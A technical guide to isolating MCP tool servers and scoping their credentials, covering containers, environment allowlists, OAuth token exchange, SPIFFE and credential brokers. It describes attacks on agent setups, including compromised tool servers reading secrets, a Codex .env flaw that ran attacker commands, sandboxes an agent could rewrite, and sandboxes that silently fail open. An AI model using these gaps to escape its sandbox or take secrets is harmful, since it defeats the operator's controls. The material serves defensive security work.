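Pynt, an API security company, studied 281 MCP configurations and put the risk of exploitation at 9% with one server, 36% with two and 92% with ten. *MCP Poses Security Risks* notes that the company didn't disclose its formula. The 92% is hard to reproduce from Pynt's own data, in which 13% of servers accept input an attacker could control. Ten servers chosen independently would include at least one of those only 75% of the time (1 − 0.87^10). Pynt's figure also covers only the chance of a vulnerable combination, not what an attacker would reach through it.

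GitGuardian (2026) counted 33,185 unique secrets on 6,943 machines infected in a supply chain attack called Shai-Hulud 2, or about 4.8 per machine. More than half of the machines were automated build systems. The average is for whole machines and doesn't show how unevenly the secrets were spread, but it suggests that twelve secrets in one place is a realistic example.

### When to merge tools

Someone has to create each identity, choose its permissions, renew its credentials and review its logs. Suppose this costs $1,000 a year per identity. Going from one identity to ten adds $9,000 a year and, in the basic case, cuts each secret's exposure by 16.3 percentage points. Separation then pays for itself if misuse of all twelve secrets could cause more than about $55,000 of damage (9,000 / 0.163). With all three complications, the threshold is about $80,000. For a company with a customer database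 and a payment key, the potential damage is probably well above both thresholds.

That doesn't mean every one of the ten identities is worth its cost. If two tools share an identity and its secrets, an attacker who takes over either one gets the other's secrets too. The extra expected damage per year is approximately:

p_A × D_B + p_B × D_A

Here D is the damage an attacker could do with a tool's secrets. Merging the tools is reasonable if this amount is less than the yearly cost of the identity that merging eliminates.

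Suppose misuse of the search key could cause $2,000 of damage and misuse of the calendar token $10,000. Giving those two tools a shared identity adds 0.02 × $12,000 = $240 a year in expected losses and saves $1,000. If misuse of the payment secrets could cause $1 million of damage, a shared identity for web search and payments would add about $20,000 a year in expected losses and save the same $1,000.

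Sharing an identity becomes riskier as the group grows, because each new tool can reach the existing tools' secrets and each existing tool can reach the new one's. If every tool has the same probability p of being compromised, adding one to a group of g tools costs about p × (D_group + g × D_new). Adding the bug tracker, whose token is worth $15,000, to the search and calendar group costs 0.02 × ($12,000 + 2 × $15,000) = $840, which is just worthwhile. Then adding chat, whose token is worth $20,000, would cost another $1,740, so chat should keep its own identity.

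Separating identities adds delay as well as expense. In one set of measurements by Taipale and Lainio, authentication between services in different trust domains added 0.03 to 15.6 milliseconds per call. Within their limits on delay, using several domains reduced expected impact by up to 36% compared with using one. They didn't include the overhead of managing each domain, so their results don't show how many identities a small team should run.

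The merging rule also doesn't account for the attribution gap, which returns whenever tools share an identity. A tool that can move money, delete data or change permissions should therefore keep its own identity, even when merging comes out slightly ahead in the calculation. In the example, the company could reasonably put web search, the calendar and the bug tracker under one identity and give each of the other seven tools its own, for eight identities in all.

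## Isolating each tool's process

Separate identities give little protection if the programs that hold them can read each other's secrets, as all ten tool servers can in the company's original setup. The company therefore has to separate the running programs first. Tools that share an identity can also share a container, since each can already use the other's secrets.

The code server is a good place to start. It edits one repository and contacts two outside services. It needs two secrets, the repository token and the package-registry token, but can currently reach all twelve.

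### Six steps for one tool

1. **Start from an empty or allowlisted environment.** On Linux and macOS, the command "env -i" starts a program with no inherited variables. Apache Magpie's *tools/agent-isolation/*, a set of scripts for launching coding agents, uses it and then passes on a short list. In the C# kit, a developer has to turn inheritance off and request the default list. This step closes the route through copied variables. The code server can still reach all twelve secrets, because it can open the configuration file.

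2. **Add only the tool's own variables.** The code server gets its two tokens and no others. They shouldn't go in the command's arguments, which other users of a Linux machine can normally see. This step closes no further route, and a compromised server can still take its own two tokens. But some secrets can be temporary. In the cloud version of Codex, OpenAI makes secrets available during setup and removes them before the agent starts work. The company could likewise install the code server's packages first and then run it without the registry token.

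3. **Run it as a separate user or in a container.** The operating system then stops the tool from reading the orchestrator's memory, its starting environment and any file that only the orchestrator's account may open. If the configuration file has those permissions, the code server is down to its own two secrets. A separate user can still open files that everyone on the machine can read, and either arrangement leaves the machine's cloud identity within reach.

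4. **Mount only the folders it needs.** A container sees none of the host's folders until someone mounts them, and the code server needs only its repository. This closes off home directories, old logs and other tools' data, but not secrets inside the repository itself. OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* for Codex includes a rule that makes a workspace writable but blocks files ending in ".env", where developers often keep keys. With a separate user, the company has to do the same job through file permissions, folder by folder.

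5. **Block the cloud metadata address.** Amazon, Google and Microsoft all use 169.254.169.254. A firewall can block it for a container's network or, on Linux, for one user account. This closes the route through the machine's cloud identity but leaves any cloud keys saved in files the tool can open. It also breaks tools that log in this way, such as file storage, which need a workload identity of their own first. Codex's network rules block local and private destinations by default, but the metadata address is in a separate range called link-local, so it is worth testing.

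6. **Limit outgoing connections.** The code server should be able to contact its code host and its package registry, and nothing else. GitHub's *Sandbox Configuration* describes a domain list of this kind for agents in automated workflows. The limit closes most of the ways to send a stolen secret out, along with any route to secrets on other machines in the company's network. The allowed services remain open. A rule that permits a code host permits every account on it, so an attacker could copy the repository token into a repository of their own.

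### The code server before and after

In the original arrangement, the entry for the code server is very short, and everything dangerous about it is inherited:

```json
"code": {
  "command": "node",
  "args": ["/opt/tools/code-server.js"]
}
```

The isolated version runs the same program in a container:

```json
"code": {
  "command": "docker",
  "args": [
    "run", "-i", "--rm",
    "--user", "1005",
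    "--cap-drop", "ALL",
    "--network", "code-only",
    "-e", "REPO_TOKEN",
    "-e", "REGISTRY_TOKEN",
    "-e", "HTTPS_PROXY=http://code-proxy:3128",
    "-v", "/srv/repos/payments:/workspace",
    "code-server:1.4.2"
  ],
  "env": {
    "REPO_TOKEN": "${REPO_TOKEN}",
    "REGISTRY_TOKEN": "${REGISTRY_TOKEN}"
  }
}
```

Orchestrators differ in how they refer to variables, but Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, documents a Docker entry with the same structure. Each "-e" followed by a bare name copies one variable into the container. Docker doesn't pass on the rest of the environment, so the first step takes almost no extra work in a container. The "-v" line mounts only the repository.

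The company has to create the "code-only" network separately, with no route to the internet. The only other program on it is a proxy that allows connections to two domains and blocks all others, including those to the metadata address.

The code server can now reach two secrets instead of twelve. If the company gave each of the ten tools its own container, the inventory grid would have 12 filled cells instead of 120. The orchestrator is no safer, though. It still holds the tokens, and it needs access to Docker to start the containers. On an ordinary installation, that access amounts to administrator control of the machine.

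On a developer's laptop, an editor's built-in sandbox may be easier. VS Code's *MCP configuration reference* describes one, available only on macOS and Linux, that can restrict each local tool server separately. The user lists the folders a server may write to and the domains it may contact. But the server can read any file unless a rule denies it, so the user has to think of every place a secret might be.

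When this sandbox is on, VS Code also approves the server's tool calls automatically, because the server runs in a controlled environment. Automatic approval is reasonable for a tool that edits files in one folder, but not for the payments server, where a fraudulent refund would go out through an allowed domain without anyone being asked to confirm it.

A writable folder can undo the isolation if the orchestrator reads its settings from there. VS Code can keep its tool server settings in the project folder, so a server with write access to the whole project could try to rewrite its own sandbox rules. The user should deny write access to that file. Gradion AI's example configuration blocks both reading and writing of the sandbox settings.

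*Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a flaw of this general kind in Codex that the security firm Check Point disclosed in December 2025. An ".env" file in a downloaded repository could point Codex to a settings folder the attacker chose, and Codex then ran commands from those settings. OpenAI has fixed the flaw, but it shows that a company should check which files in a shared folder its orchestrator trusts.

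### Allowlists and name filters

Unlike an allowlist, a name filter passes on every variable except those whose names look secret. Codex uses a filter for the shell commands its agent runs, removing any variable with KEY, SECRET or TOKEN in its name. The two methods make different mistakes:

| Variable | What it holds | Name filter (KEY, SECRET, TOKEN) | Short allowlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| DATABASE_URL | Often an address with the password inside it | Passes it on, wrongly | Blocks it |
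| GITHUB_TOKEN | A token the code server may need | Blocks it, wrongly | Blocks it until someone declares it |
| MAX_TOKENS | A harmless limit on the length of a reply | Blocks it, wrongly | Blocks it until someone declares it |
| HTTPS_PROXY | The company's proxy, sometimes with a password | Passes it on | Blocks it, which may cut the tool off |
| SSH_AUTH_SOCK | The location of a program that logs in with the user's SSH keys | Passes it on, wrongly | Depends on the list |

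A longer filter catches more secrets. Gemini CLI looks for eight terms in variable names, including PASSWORD and AUTH, and checks values for patterns such as private keys and web addresses that contain a password. It also filters a fixed list of names that includes DATABASE_URL. Its documentation still describes the filtering as "best effort". A longer filter also produces more false alarms. Read literally, the AUTH rule would remove GIT_AUTHOR_NAME, which holds the name a developer puts on their commits, and the fixed list includes CLIENT_ID, which is often public.

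Allowlists can also let authority through. SSH_AUTH_SOCK contains only the location of a socket, not a secret, but a program that can connect to that socket can log in to other servers as the user. Magpie's scripts pass the variable on even though they strip everything that looks like a credential, and Magpie warns that nothing will then stop some agents from running "git push". Bernstein's *Environment variable isolation*, which describes a program that launches several coding agents, also includes the variable in its basic list. The code server in the example doesn't need it, because it logs in with a token.

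Proxy settings can also leak passwords. In *Filter environment variables*, Heimes (2026) proposes a filter for Fromager, a program that builds Python packages from other people's code. The filter would always let the proxy variables through, whatever the user configures, so any password in them would reach every build script.

The most important difference between a filter and an allowlist is how they handle a variable nobody has thought about. If a colleague later adds a secret called CUSTOMER_DB, a filter will probably pass it to every tool without anyone noticing, while an allowlist will withhold it, and the one tool that needs it will fail until someone declares it. Assay's *Environment Filtering Reference*, which documents a program that runs other programs in a sandbox, rates that program's pattern filter "medium" and suitable for trusted code, and recommends a strict mode for untrusted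 code.

Filters suit shell commands better than tool servers, because a coding agent may run any program on the machine and nobody can list in advance every variable those programs need. Even for shell commands, OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* suggests starting from an empty or trimmed environment and adding what the task requires. A tool server has a known job, so using a filter alone is hard to justify.

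### Why readable files undo a clean environment

If the company stops after the first two steps, an auditor who lists each server's variables will find nothing wrong, but all ten servers can still read the configuration file.

The orchestrator itself may copy the environment into a file. Vaughan (2026), in *The Shell Snapshot Blind Spot*, reported in July that Codex saved a snapshot of the user's shell, with its variables in plain text, in a folder under the home directory. The snapshot left out only the two variables that record the current and previous folders, so a tool server with a clean environment could still have read the rest from the file. Gemini CLI also keeps its logins for remote tool servers in a file in the user's home directory.

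Koda, a program with a sandbox for shell tools, used to give those tools its entire environment, according to a comment in its source code. The sandbox could restrict which files a command opened, but the keys in that environment were already in the command's memory.

Many sandboxes also protect files from damage more than from theft. On macOS, Gemini CLI's default sandbox profile limits writing to the project folder and a few others, but allows broad reading and network access. An earlier version of Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code described a similar default, in which sandboxed commands could read the whole computer except certain folders. These defaults stop an agent from deleting a user's photos, but still let it read files that an attacker may want to steal.

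Some sandboxes don't cover tool servers. The one built into Claude Code covers shell commands, but Anthropic says local tool servers "run with your full access". Docker's *MCP gateway* documentation similarly warns that local tool servers run on the host, outside Docker's agent sandboxes. If a server's start command launches a container, that container gets ordinary Docker isolation, not the sandbox's.

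Anthropic suggests running Claude Code and everything it starts in a container or virtual machine. This protects the rest of the computer and is well worth doing on a laptop full of personal files, but it doesn't separate the tools from each other. If the ten tool servers and their twelve secrets all move into one container, the code server can still reach all twelve secrets.

### Users, containers and virtual machines

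| Method | What separates the tool from the rest | Start-up cost | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate user | File permissions and the operating system's rules for accounts | Almost none | Low, plus a careful check of permissions |
| Container | Its own files, process list and network settings, on a shared kernel | Usually about a second or less once the image is on the machine | Moderate: an image to build and update for each tool |
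| Virtual machine | Its own kernel, on simulated hardware | From a fraction of a second for a stripped-down one to a minute for a full one | High: another operating system to update, and more memory |

All programs on a machine normally share the kernel, the core of the operating system. An attacker who finds a flaw in the kernel can escape from a separate user account or a container. Escaping from a virtual machine usually requires a flaw in the software that runs it, and that software exposes much less to attack than the kernel does.

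A tool is more likely to escape its isolation through a careless setting than through a rare flaw. Mounting the whole home directory into a container restores the access that the third step removed, and mounting the Docker socket gives the tool control of every other container, as it did at Kestra. Separate users are the easiest method to get wrong, because a new account can read everything that is open to all users. A container starts with no access to the host's files, so a forgotten setting tends to cause an error rather than a leak.

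An orchestrator typically starts a local tool server once per session, so an extra second of start-up time is barely noticeable. The delay becomes a real problem if the company wants a fresh environment for every task.

Containers are probably the right default for this company. On machines that can't run Docker, a separate user account for each tool is a fair substitute. A virtual machine makes most sense for the code server, which downloads packages and runs build scripts that strangers wrote. The breakout rates in the earlier exposure estimate were invented, so the company would need its own figures to judge whether the virtual machine is worthwhile.

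### When isolation breaks a tool

The main objection to isolating tools is that it breaks them, and it does, often in confusing ways. *Codex CLI MCP Environment Variables*, by cmwen, describes a tool server that started normally under Codex and then failed every request because the keys set in the terminal never reached it. In *Cursor 1.0 broke ENV forwarding from Cursor -> MCP server*, a user complained that an update had cut the team's tool servers off from each person's secrets. Gemini CLI's filter removed two variables that describe the terminal, so editors such as vim would not start.

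Model Context Protocol's compatibility warning to C# developers covers the same kind of failure. A project under this pressure may give up and pass everything on, as Crush did. On 28 January 2026, Gemini CLI accepted *Fix unintended credential exposure to MCP Servers* (Adib234, 2026), which made filtering compulsory for local tool servers. Two weeks later, *Revert unintended credentials exposure* (Adib234, 2026) undid it without giving a reason. Breakage is a plausible explanation, but nothing in the revert confirms it.

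The review of the original change shows how hard it is to decide which variables a tool server should receive. Google's automated reviewer first objected that an extension's secret settings would reach the extension's own tool server. When the next version withheld them, the reviewer objected that this would probably break the extension. Gemini CLI now follows a sensible rule, according to its current documentation. It filters inherited variables again but passes on any variable that the user or an extension has explicitly set for a server, because setting it amounts to consent.

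The best general answer to the objection is also to give each tool a default set of environment variables that nearly every program needs, plus any that someone declares for that tool. The C# kit's default set includes the search path, the home directory and standard system folders, and a developer can add the tool's key in one line. Google's *Making Gemini CLI extensions easier to use* explains that extension authors can list each variable their extension needs and mark the sensitive ones, which Gemini CLI stores in the system's keychain. Apache Magpie's *RFC-AI-0002* shows how to pass in a GitHub token for a single session when it is needed only occasionally.

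To repair the code server, the company can declare GITHUB_TOKEN in that server's own entry, which affects only that server. Gemini CLI also has a general setting for variables that the filter should never remove, but other tools could presumably inherit the token if it were put there. Access to folders and domains can be kept narrow in the same way. When a tool fails in a sandbox, Anthropic recommends allowing the specific folder it needs instead of letting the tool run outside the sandbox.

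The objection is strongest for small teams with many third-party tools, because someone has to work out what each tool needs, which may not be documented. Running a test copy of the tool and adding one variable at a time works but takes patience. Such a team could start with the tools that hold the most dangerous secrets and those that run strangers' code.

A sandbox can fail without anyone noticing. On Ubuntu 24.04 and later, a default security policy blocks bubblewrap, the program Claude Code uses for its sandbox on Linux, until an administrator adds an exception. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. The "failIfUnavailable" setting makes Claude Code exit instead, and companies that rely on the sandbox should turn it on.

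## Giving each tool its own identity

Even in a working sandbox, the code server still holds two secrets of its own, and an attacker who takes over the server gets both. How bad that is depends on the kind of credential. A tool identity is an identity that the company issues to one tool server, with its own credentials, permissions and log entries. The company can provide one in four ways, listed here from simplest to strongest:

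| Choice | What the tool holds | What a thief can do with a copy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate narrow key | A long-lived key with few permissions | Use it until somebody replaces it | Creating and renewing keys by hand |
| Short-lived OAuth token | A token for one service | Use it at that service until it expires | An authorisation server to issue tokens |
| Workload identity | A short-lived certificate or token from the platform | Impersonate the tool until it expires | An identity service on every machine |
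| Credential broker | No secret for the outside service | Nothing, since there is no copy to take | A central service that holds every secret |

These can be combined. A tool often uses a workload identity to prove itself to the authorisation server or the broker.

### A separate narrow key for each tool

The company creates a key for each tool at each outside service and gives each key only the permissions the tool needs. For example, the code server's repository token could cover one repository and let the server propose changes but not delete the repository or change its settings.

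Each of the company's twelve secrets already belongs to one tool, so the company mostly needs to cut permissions. It also has to avoid reusing keys. If it later adds a release-notes tool that reads the same repository, that tool should get its own read-only token. The company can then see in the code host's log which tool made each request, and can cancel one token without breaking the other tool.

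Giving each tool its own identity needs no new software, but it depends on what the outside service offers. Some services issue only one kind of key, with all the permissions of the account. The company then needs a separate account for each tool, and may have to pay for the extra accounts.

A narrow key's weakness is that it lasts a long time. If the company replaces its keys every 90 days and a thief copies one at a random moment, the key will work for another 45 days on average. A token that expires after an hour would work for another 30 minutes on average. As with cloud credentials, the shorter life helps only once the attacker has lost access to the tool.

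### Short-lived tokens for one service

In OAuth, an authorisation server issues access tokens to a client, which presents them to a service. Most are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has them. *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* (Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig) says that such a token should therefore be valid for only one audience and for a specific scope, meaning a kind of access such as "files:read".

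The authorisation server needs the address of the service where the client will use a token before it can set the token's audience. The client supplies this address in a resource indicator, a request parameter called "resource". The authorisation server then writes a matching audience into the token.

In an example from the standard, a user lets a client read their calendar and contacts, which are on two different services. The client requests a separate token for each service. If the calendar service is hostile, it can't use its token to read the contacts. If the client had requested one token for both services, either service could have used it to access the other.

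The authorisation server in this example also returns a refresh token, a longer-lived secret for getting new access tokens. The refresh token still covers everything the user originally approved, so a thief who copies it can also request a contacts token. If a program keeps a one-hour access token and its refresh token in the same readable file, the short expiry gives the company little protection. MCP requires authorisation servers to replace refresh tokens regularly for clients that can't keep a secret, such as most desktop programs.

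Resource indicators also help with services that host many customers. Campbell and colleagues recommend using an address that identifies the customer's part of the service, so that a token for one customer does not work for another customer's data.

Model Context Protocol (MCP) has required clients to send the resource parameter since its June 2025 revision, whether or not the authorisation server supports it. But an authorisation server may ignore the parameter and issue a token that works everywhere, and OAuth has no standard way to indicate to the client which resource was accepted. The tool server's own audience check, which MCP also requires, is therefore the dependable safeguard.

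A client can accumulate scopes over time. When a call fails because the token lacks a scope, the MCP specification recommends that the client request a new token with the old scopes plus the missing one. This saves users from repeated approvals, but a client that starts with "files:read" may later gain "files:write" and keep it for calls that only read. If a server doesn't specify which scopes a call needs, the client requests every scope the server advertises. That list is meant to be minimal, so a developer who puts every scope on it gives these tokens far more access than they need. The company can prevent both problems by setting the maximum scopes for each tool at the authorisation server.

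### One token exchange, step by step

A token for a tool server has the wrong audience for the outside service behind it. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how the tool server can trade one token for another.

Suppose the company turns its documents server into a remote service, and an employee called Alice asks the agent to summarise a contract.

1. The orchestrator calls the documents server with a token that names Alice as the user and the documents server as the audience.
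2. The documents server checks this token and sends it to the authorisation server as the "subject token", which identifies the person it is working for. It adds an "actor token" that identifies the documents server itself, and says which service and scope it wants.
3. The authorisation server authenticates the documents server, validates both tokens and checks its policy. Alice's token may contain a field called "may_act", which names the party that can act for her.
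4. If everything is in order, the authorisation server issues a new token for the document store.
5. The documents server presents the new token to the store, which checks it and returns the contract.

The request in the second step looks like this, without the character encoding and the header in which the documents server authenticates itself:

```http
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: auth.acme.example

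grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
&resource=https://store.acme.example/api
&scope=documents:read
&subject_token=(the token from the orchestrator)
&subject_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
&actor_token=(the documents server's own token)
&actor_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:jwt
```

The new token is a signed list of fields:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://auth.acme.example",
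  "sub": "alice@acme.example",
  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://acme.example/tools/documents" },
  "aud": "https://store.acme.example/api",
  "scope": "documents:read",
  "exp": 1796472060
}
```

| Field | What it holds | What the document store must check |
|---|---|---|
| iss | The authorisation server that issued the token | The store trusts this issuer, and the signature matches the issuer's key |
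| sub | The user | Alice may open this contract |
| act | The tool acting for the user | The documents server may act for users here |
| aud | The service for which the token is valid | It is this store |
| scope | The permitted kind of access | It covers the request |
| exp | The expiry time, in seconds since 1970 | The time has not passed |

Jones and colleagues leave the token's format and most of the validation rules to each deployment, so the company has to confirm that the store makes all six checks. If the store skips the audience check, for example, it will accept a token meant for the calendar.

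The actor token is optional. Without it, the new token identifies only Alice, and the store can't distinguish her own requests from the tool's. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation, and they call it delegation when the token identifies both Alice and the tool. Impersonation brings back the attribution gap, so the company should require an actor token.

Token exchange limits what a thief can do with a stolen token. A hostile search server that copied Alice's first token could not exchange it for a document-store token, because it can't authenticate as the documents server. But Jones and colleagues warn that if the authorisation server doesn't authenticate its clients, anyone with a stolen token could exchange it for others. The thief could also present the first token directly to the documents server until the token expires.

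An attacker who controls the documents server can exchange the token of each user who calls it. The damage is smaller than in the original arrangement, where the single document-store token would have given the attacker access to everyone's documents, including those of employees who never used the agent.

The drawbacks are an extra network request whenever the tool needs a new token, and a dependence on the authorisation server being available. The company also can't assume that cancelling Alice's first token cancels the second, because the exchange creates no lasting link between them. This is a good reason to make the second one expire quickly. In the standard's example, it lasts one minute.

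### Why MCP forbids passing a token through

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the documents server from forwarding Alice's original token to the store, although that would be simpler. The server must use a separate token issued by the store's own authorisation server.

Forwarding would work only if the store accepted a token issued for the documents server, or if one token were valid at both. The Model Context Protocol security guide describes three risks of this arrangement. Anyone holding the token can call the store directly, bypassing the documents server's rate limits and request checks. The store's log may attribute a request to the wrong program, which makes an incident harder to investigate. An attacker who compromises one service can also use the tokens it receives at every other service that accepts them.

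The guide also argues that a server that only forwards requests today may need its own controls later, and that these will be easier to add if it already has separate tokens. This is sensible, but the first three reasons are enough to justify the ban.

Developers have had trouble complying. *Token Audience Validation and Security Compliance*, a design record for an MCP server that connects to the file-sharing program Nextcloud, says the server was sending the tokens it received straight to Nextcloud. Under the planned replacement, each token would name both the MCP server and Nextcloud as audiences by default, and users could opt in to token exchange instead.

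The project considers both modes compliant. The default seems weaker, since Campbell and colleagues warn that services sharing a multi-audience token need a high degree of trust in each other. If the MCP server forwards the same token to Nextcloud, the default is also hard to reconcile with the requirement for a separate token.

peteski22 (2025), in *MCP's Identity Crisis*, blames the specification for this kind of difficulty, because it banned passthrough without giving developers a standard way to log in to the outside service. The criticism was about the June 2025 version. Newer versions let a server send the user to a web page in the middle of a call, which a developer can use for a second sign-in. They still leave the details of that sign-in to the developer, so the complaint is partly justified.

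### Company sign-on

If 200 employees each have to approve ten remote tools, they will face 2,000 consent screens in total, and most people will stop reading them. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes an optional extension that moves these approvals to the company's identity provider, the service employees use to sign in to work applications.

1. Alice signs in to the orchestrator through the identity provider. The orchestrator keeps the resulting ID token, a signed statement of who she is.
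2. When it needs the documents server, the orchestrator asks the identity provider to exchange the ID token for an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, or ID-JAG. The provider first checks the company's policy, such as whether Alice belongs to a group that may use this tool.
3. The orchestrator presents the ID-JAG to the documents server's authorisation server, which issues an access token.
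4. The orchestrator calls the documents server with the access token.

The orchestrator can't skip the second step and present the ID token directly, because an ID token's audience is the orchestrator. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) requires the ID-JAG to name the identity provider, the user, the client that will act for the user and the authorisation server that may accept it. The ID-JAG also has a unique identifier and an expiry time, and can list a resource and scopes. The authorisation server checks the signature, issuer, audience and expiry, then applies its own policy, so it can still refuse the request or grant less access.

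It also has to match Alice to an account. MCP recommends using the identity provider's permanent identifier for her, with her email address as a fallback for older accounts. With the fallback, a new employee who is given a departed employee's email address could also get that person's account.

Anthropic built the first implementation of the extension. According to Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors*, an administrator authorises a connector once, and employees get access through the groups they already belong to. Carleton (2026) announced in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* on 18 June that the extension was stable and that Microsoft and Okta were also adopting it.

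The company mainly gains a single list of who may use which tool, but employees no longer see a consent screen where they might notice something odd. An attacker who steals the saved ID token and can authenticate as the orchestrator could also request a grant for every tool Alice may use, so a local tool server must not be able to read the orchestrator's credential store.

The flow gives the orchestrator access to the tool server, but the documents server still needs a token exchange or its own secret to reach the store.

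### What the July 2026 revision of MCP changed

Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes the current Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification as "hardening authorization". Most of the authorisation changes in MCP's *Key Changes* (2026) concern orchestrators that deal with several authorisation servers.

Such an orchestrator is open to a mix-up attack. Each tool server tells the orchestrator which authorisation server to use, so a compromised tool server can name an authorisation server that the attacker runs. The attacker then tries to make the orchestrator send that server an authorisation code issued by an honest one. Clients exchange these short-lived codes for access tokens, so the attacker could gain access to an uncompromised tool. Model Context Protocol (2026) says this kind of attack is more common where one client uses many servers, as in the ten-tool company.

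The revision counters it with an "iss" field, in which the authorisation server identifies itself when it returns a code. The client must compare this field with the issuer it recorded at the start and discard the response if they differ.

The protection is incomplete because authorisation servers should send the field but don't have to. If a server neither sends it nor advertises support for it, the client continues anyway. The protection depends on the honest server sending the field, so the company should check that every authorisation server it relies on does so. MCP's maintainers expect a later revision to make the field compulsory.

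Clients must now also store their registration credentials separately for each authorisation server and never reuse them with another. If a compromised tool server names a new authorisation server, the orchestrator has to register with it instead of presenting its existing credentials.

The revision deprecates dynamic client registration, which lets any program sign itself up with an authorisation server. The consent-cookie attack on proxies depends on this feature and remains possible at proxies that still support it. Under MCP's new deprecation policy, the feature will stay for at least twelve months. Clients that use it must now state what type of application they are, because some authorisation servers assumed that desktop programs were websites and rejected them.

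The preferred replacement is a Client ID Metadata Document. The client identifies itself with a web address, and the authorisation server reads a description of the client from that address. An attacker can't easily publish a description on someone else's domain. But many desktop programs receive the result of a sign-in at "localhost", the computer's address for itself. According to the MCP specification, the document alone can't stop another local program from impersonating them there.

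MCP no longer has sessions, so a server that needs to keep data between calls gives the model a handle, such as a shopping basket number, and the model sends it back as an ordinary argument. The handle passes through the model's input, where an attacker may be able to read it or substitute another. The security guide says servers must not treat a handle as proof of identity, and recommends tying each one to the user named in the access token.

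The changes to tokens and registration make no difference to the tools that the company runs as local processes, which still take their credentials from the environment.

### Workload identity with SPIFFE

To exchange a token, the documents server has to prove its identity. If it uses a password, the company has to store that password somewhere, which is the original problem again. A workload identity avoids this because the platform issues it to a running program after checking what the program is and where it runs.

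SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is an open standard for such identities. For the code server it would work as follows:

1. The company gives the tool a name, such as "spiffe://acme.example/tools/code", and records how to recognise it, for example by its container image and user account.
2. When the code server starts, it connects to a service on the same machine, called the Workload API, and asks for its identity. It presents no password and doesn't need to know its own name.
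3. The service works out which process is calling, using information from the operating system, and looks up the matching name.
4. It returns a short-lived identity document. This is either a certificate with a private key, or a token for an audience that the code server has specified.
5. The code server presents the document to another service, which verifies it against the company's public keys. It gets a new one before the old one expires.

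SPIFFE recommends certificates wherever possible, because anyone who intercepts a token can reuse it. With a certificate, the tool proves that it has the private key without sending it. Malicious code inside the tool can still copy the key, but the copy soon stops working.

Unlike a cloud metadata service, SPIFFE can recognise individual processes, so web search and file storage could share a machine and receive different identities.

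Separate identities work only if the tools are properly isolated. SPIFFE relies on the company to stop one program from stealing credentials issued to another. If the tools still share one account and the identity service recognises programs by their account, the web search tool will receive the same identity as the payments tool.

An administrator can also grant one process several identities. According to the SPIFFE Workload API specification, a program that requests a token without naming an identity gets a token for each identity it is entitled to. Giving a tool a second identity in case it needs one later widens what that tool can reach.

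The larger limitation is that most outside services don't accept SPIFFE documents. A chat service, for example, requires its own token. The main cloud providers can exchange an outside identity token for temporary cloud credentials, so the file storage tool could use those instead of its storage key. For most of the other tools, the workload identity is useful for authenticating to the authorisation server or the broker.

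Somebody also has to run the identity service on every machine. If it stops, each tool will fail when its current document expires. That is a lot to maintain for ten tools on one computer, but it is reasonable for a company that has many machines and already runs its software in containers.

### A broker that adds the secret

A credential broker holds secrets and uses them on a tool's behalf, so the tool never sees them. The company could turn the code server's existing proxy into one.

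It would remove the repository token from the container. When the code server wants a list of proposed changes, it sends a request with no credential:

```http
GET /repos/acme/payments/pulls HTTP/1.1
Host: api.codehost.example
```

The broker first identifies the caller. It can rely on the network, since only the code server is connected to this one, or ask for a SPIFFE certificate. It then checks that the code server may send this kind of request to this address, deletes any credential the tool has supplied, and adds the real one:

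```http
GET /repos/acme/payments/pulls HTTP/1.1
Host: api.codehost.example
Authorization: Bearer (repository token)
```

The code host sees an ordinary request and replies, and the broker passes the reply back.

The domain list alone doesn't stop an attacker from logging in to their own account at the code host, but deleting the tool's own credential does. Every request then carries the company's token, and if that token covers only one repository, the attacker can't write anywhere else.

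An ordinary proxy passes encrypted traffic through without reading it, so it can't add a header. The broker has to decrypt the request and open a second encrypted connection to the code host, and the tool has to trust the broker's certificate. If the code host redirects the request to a different address, the broker must not send the secret there. It should also block any page that repeats request headers in its reply, because the tool could read the secret from them.

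Some secrets can't be supplied in a header. The customer database needs a broker that can perform the database's login procedure. The company also needs a service that signs refunds without ever releasing the signing key.

Anthropic and Docker have both built brokers for coding agents. When Anthropic launched the web version of Claude Code in October 2025, it said that the user's git credentials stay outside the sandbox. The git program inside the sandbox logs in to a proxy with its own limited credential. The proxy checks the operation, including whether the agent is pushing to the permitted branch, and then attaches the real token. Docker's agent sandboxes use a proxy on the host computer that adds the API key for the service each request is going to. This works with many services, but any program in the sandbox can use the keys through the proxy. Anthropic's proxy handles only git but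 has tighter control over what the agent does with it.

A broker has two main drawbacks. It holds every secret, much like the AI gateways that attackers stole secrets from, and a compromised tool can still request actions through it. An attacker who has compromised the code server can't copy the repository token, but can ask the broker to submit malicious code for as long as the attack lasts. The broker will supply a valid token each time, which makes it a possible confused deputy.

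In the exposure estimate, a broker would not reduce the 2% yearly chance that someone misuses a separate secret, because the attacker can act through the broker. If the broker has a 1% yearly chance of compromise, it adds as much risk as the shared fault did, including a 1% chance of losing all twelve secrets at once.

The estimate leaves out how long the misuse lasts, which is what a broker helps most to reduce. Once the company shuts down the compromised tool, the attacker has no key to keep using, so nobody has to replace one. The broker also records every use of every secret in one place. A tool that breaks out of its container finds no keys to outside services in other tools' containers, although it may be able to use those tools' identities while it is there.

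A broker therefore makes most sense for powerful keys that the outside service doesn't offer in short-lived form. The company might use a broker for the code and payments servers, token exchange for documents, and a workload identity for file storage. Web search can keep its key, since a thief could only run searches with it.

### Where the standards stand in late 2026

The IETF, which publishes most internet standards, finished its specifications for token exchange and resource indicators in 2020, but the work on agents is much less settled.

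The ID-JAG is still a draft. An IETF working group has adopted it, but the May 2026 version was due to expire on 22 November, and such drafts can change at any time. MCP's company sign-on extension is described as "stable" even though it depends on this draft.

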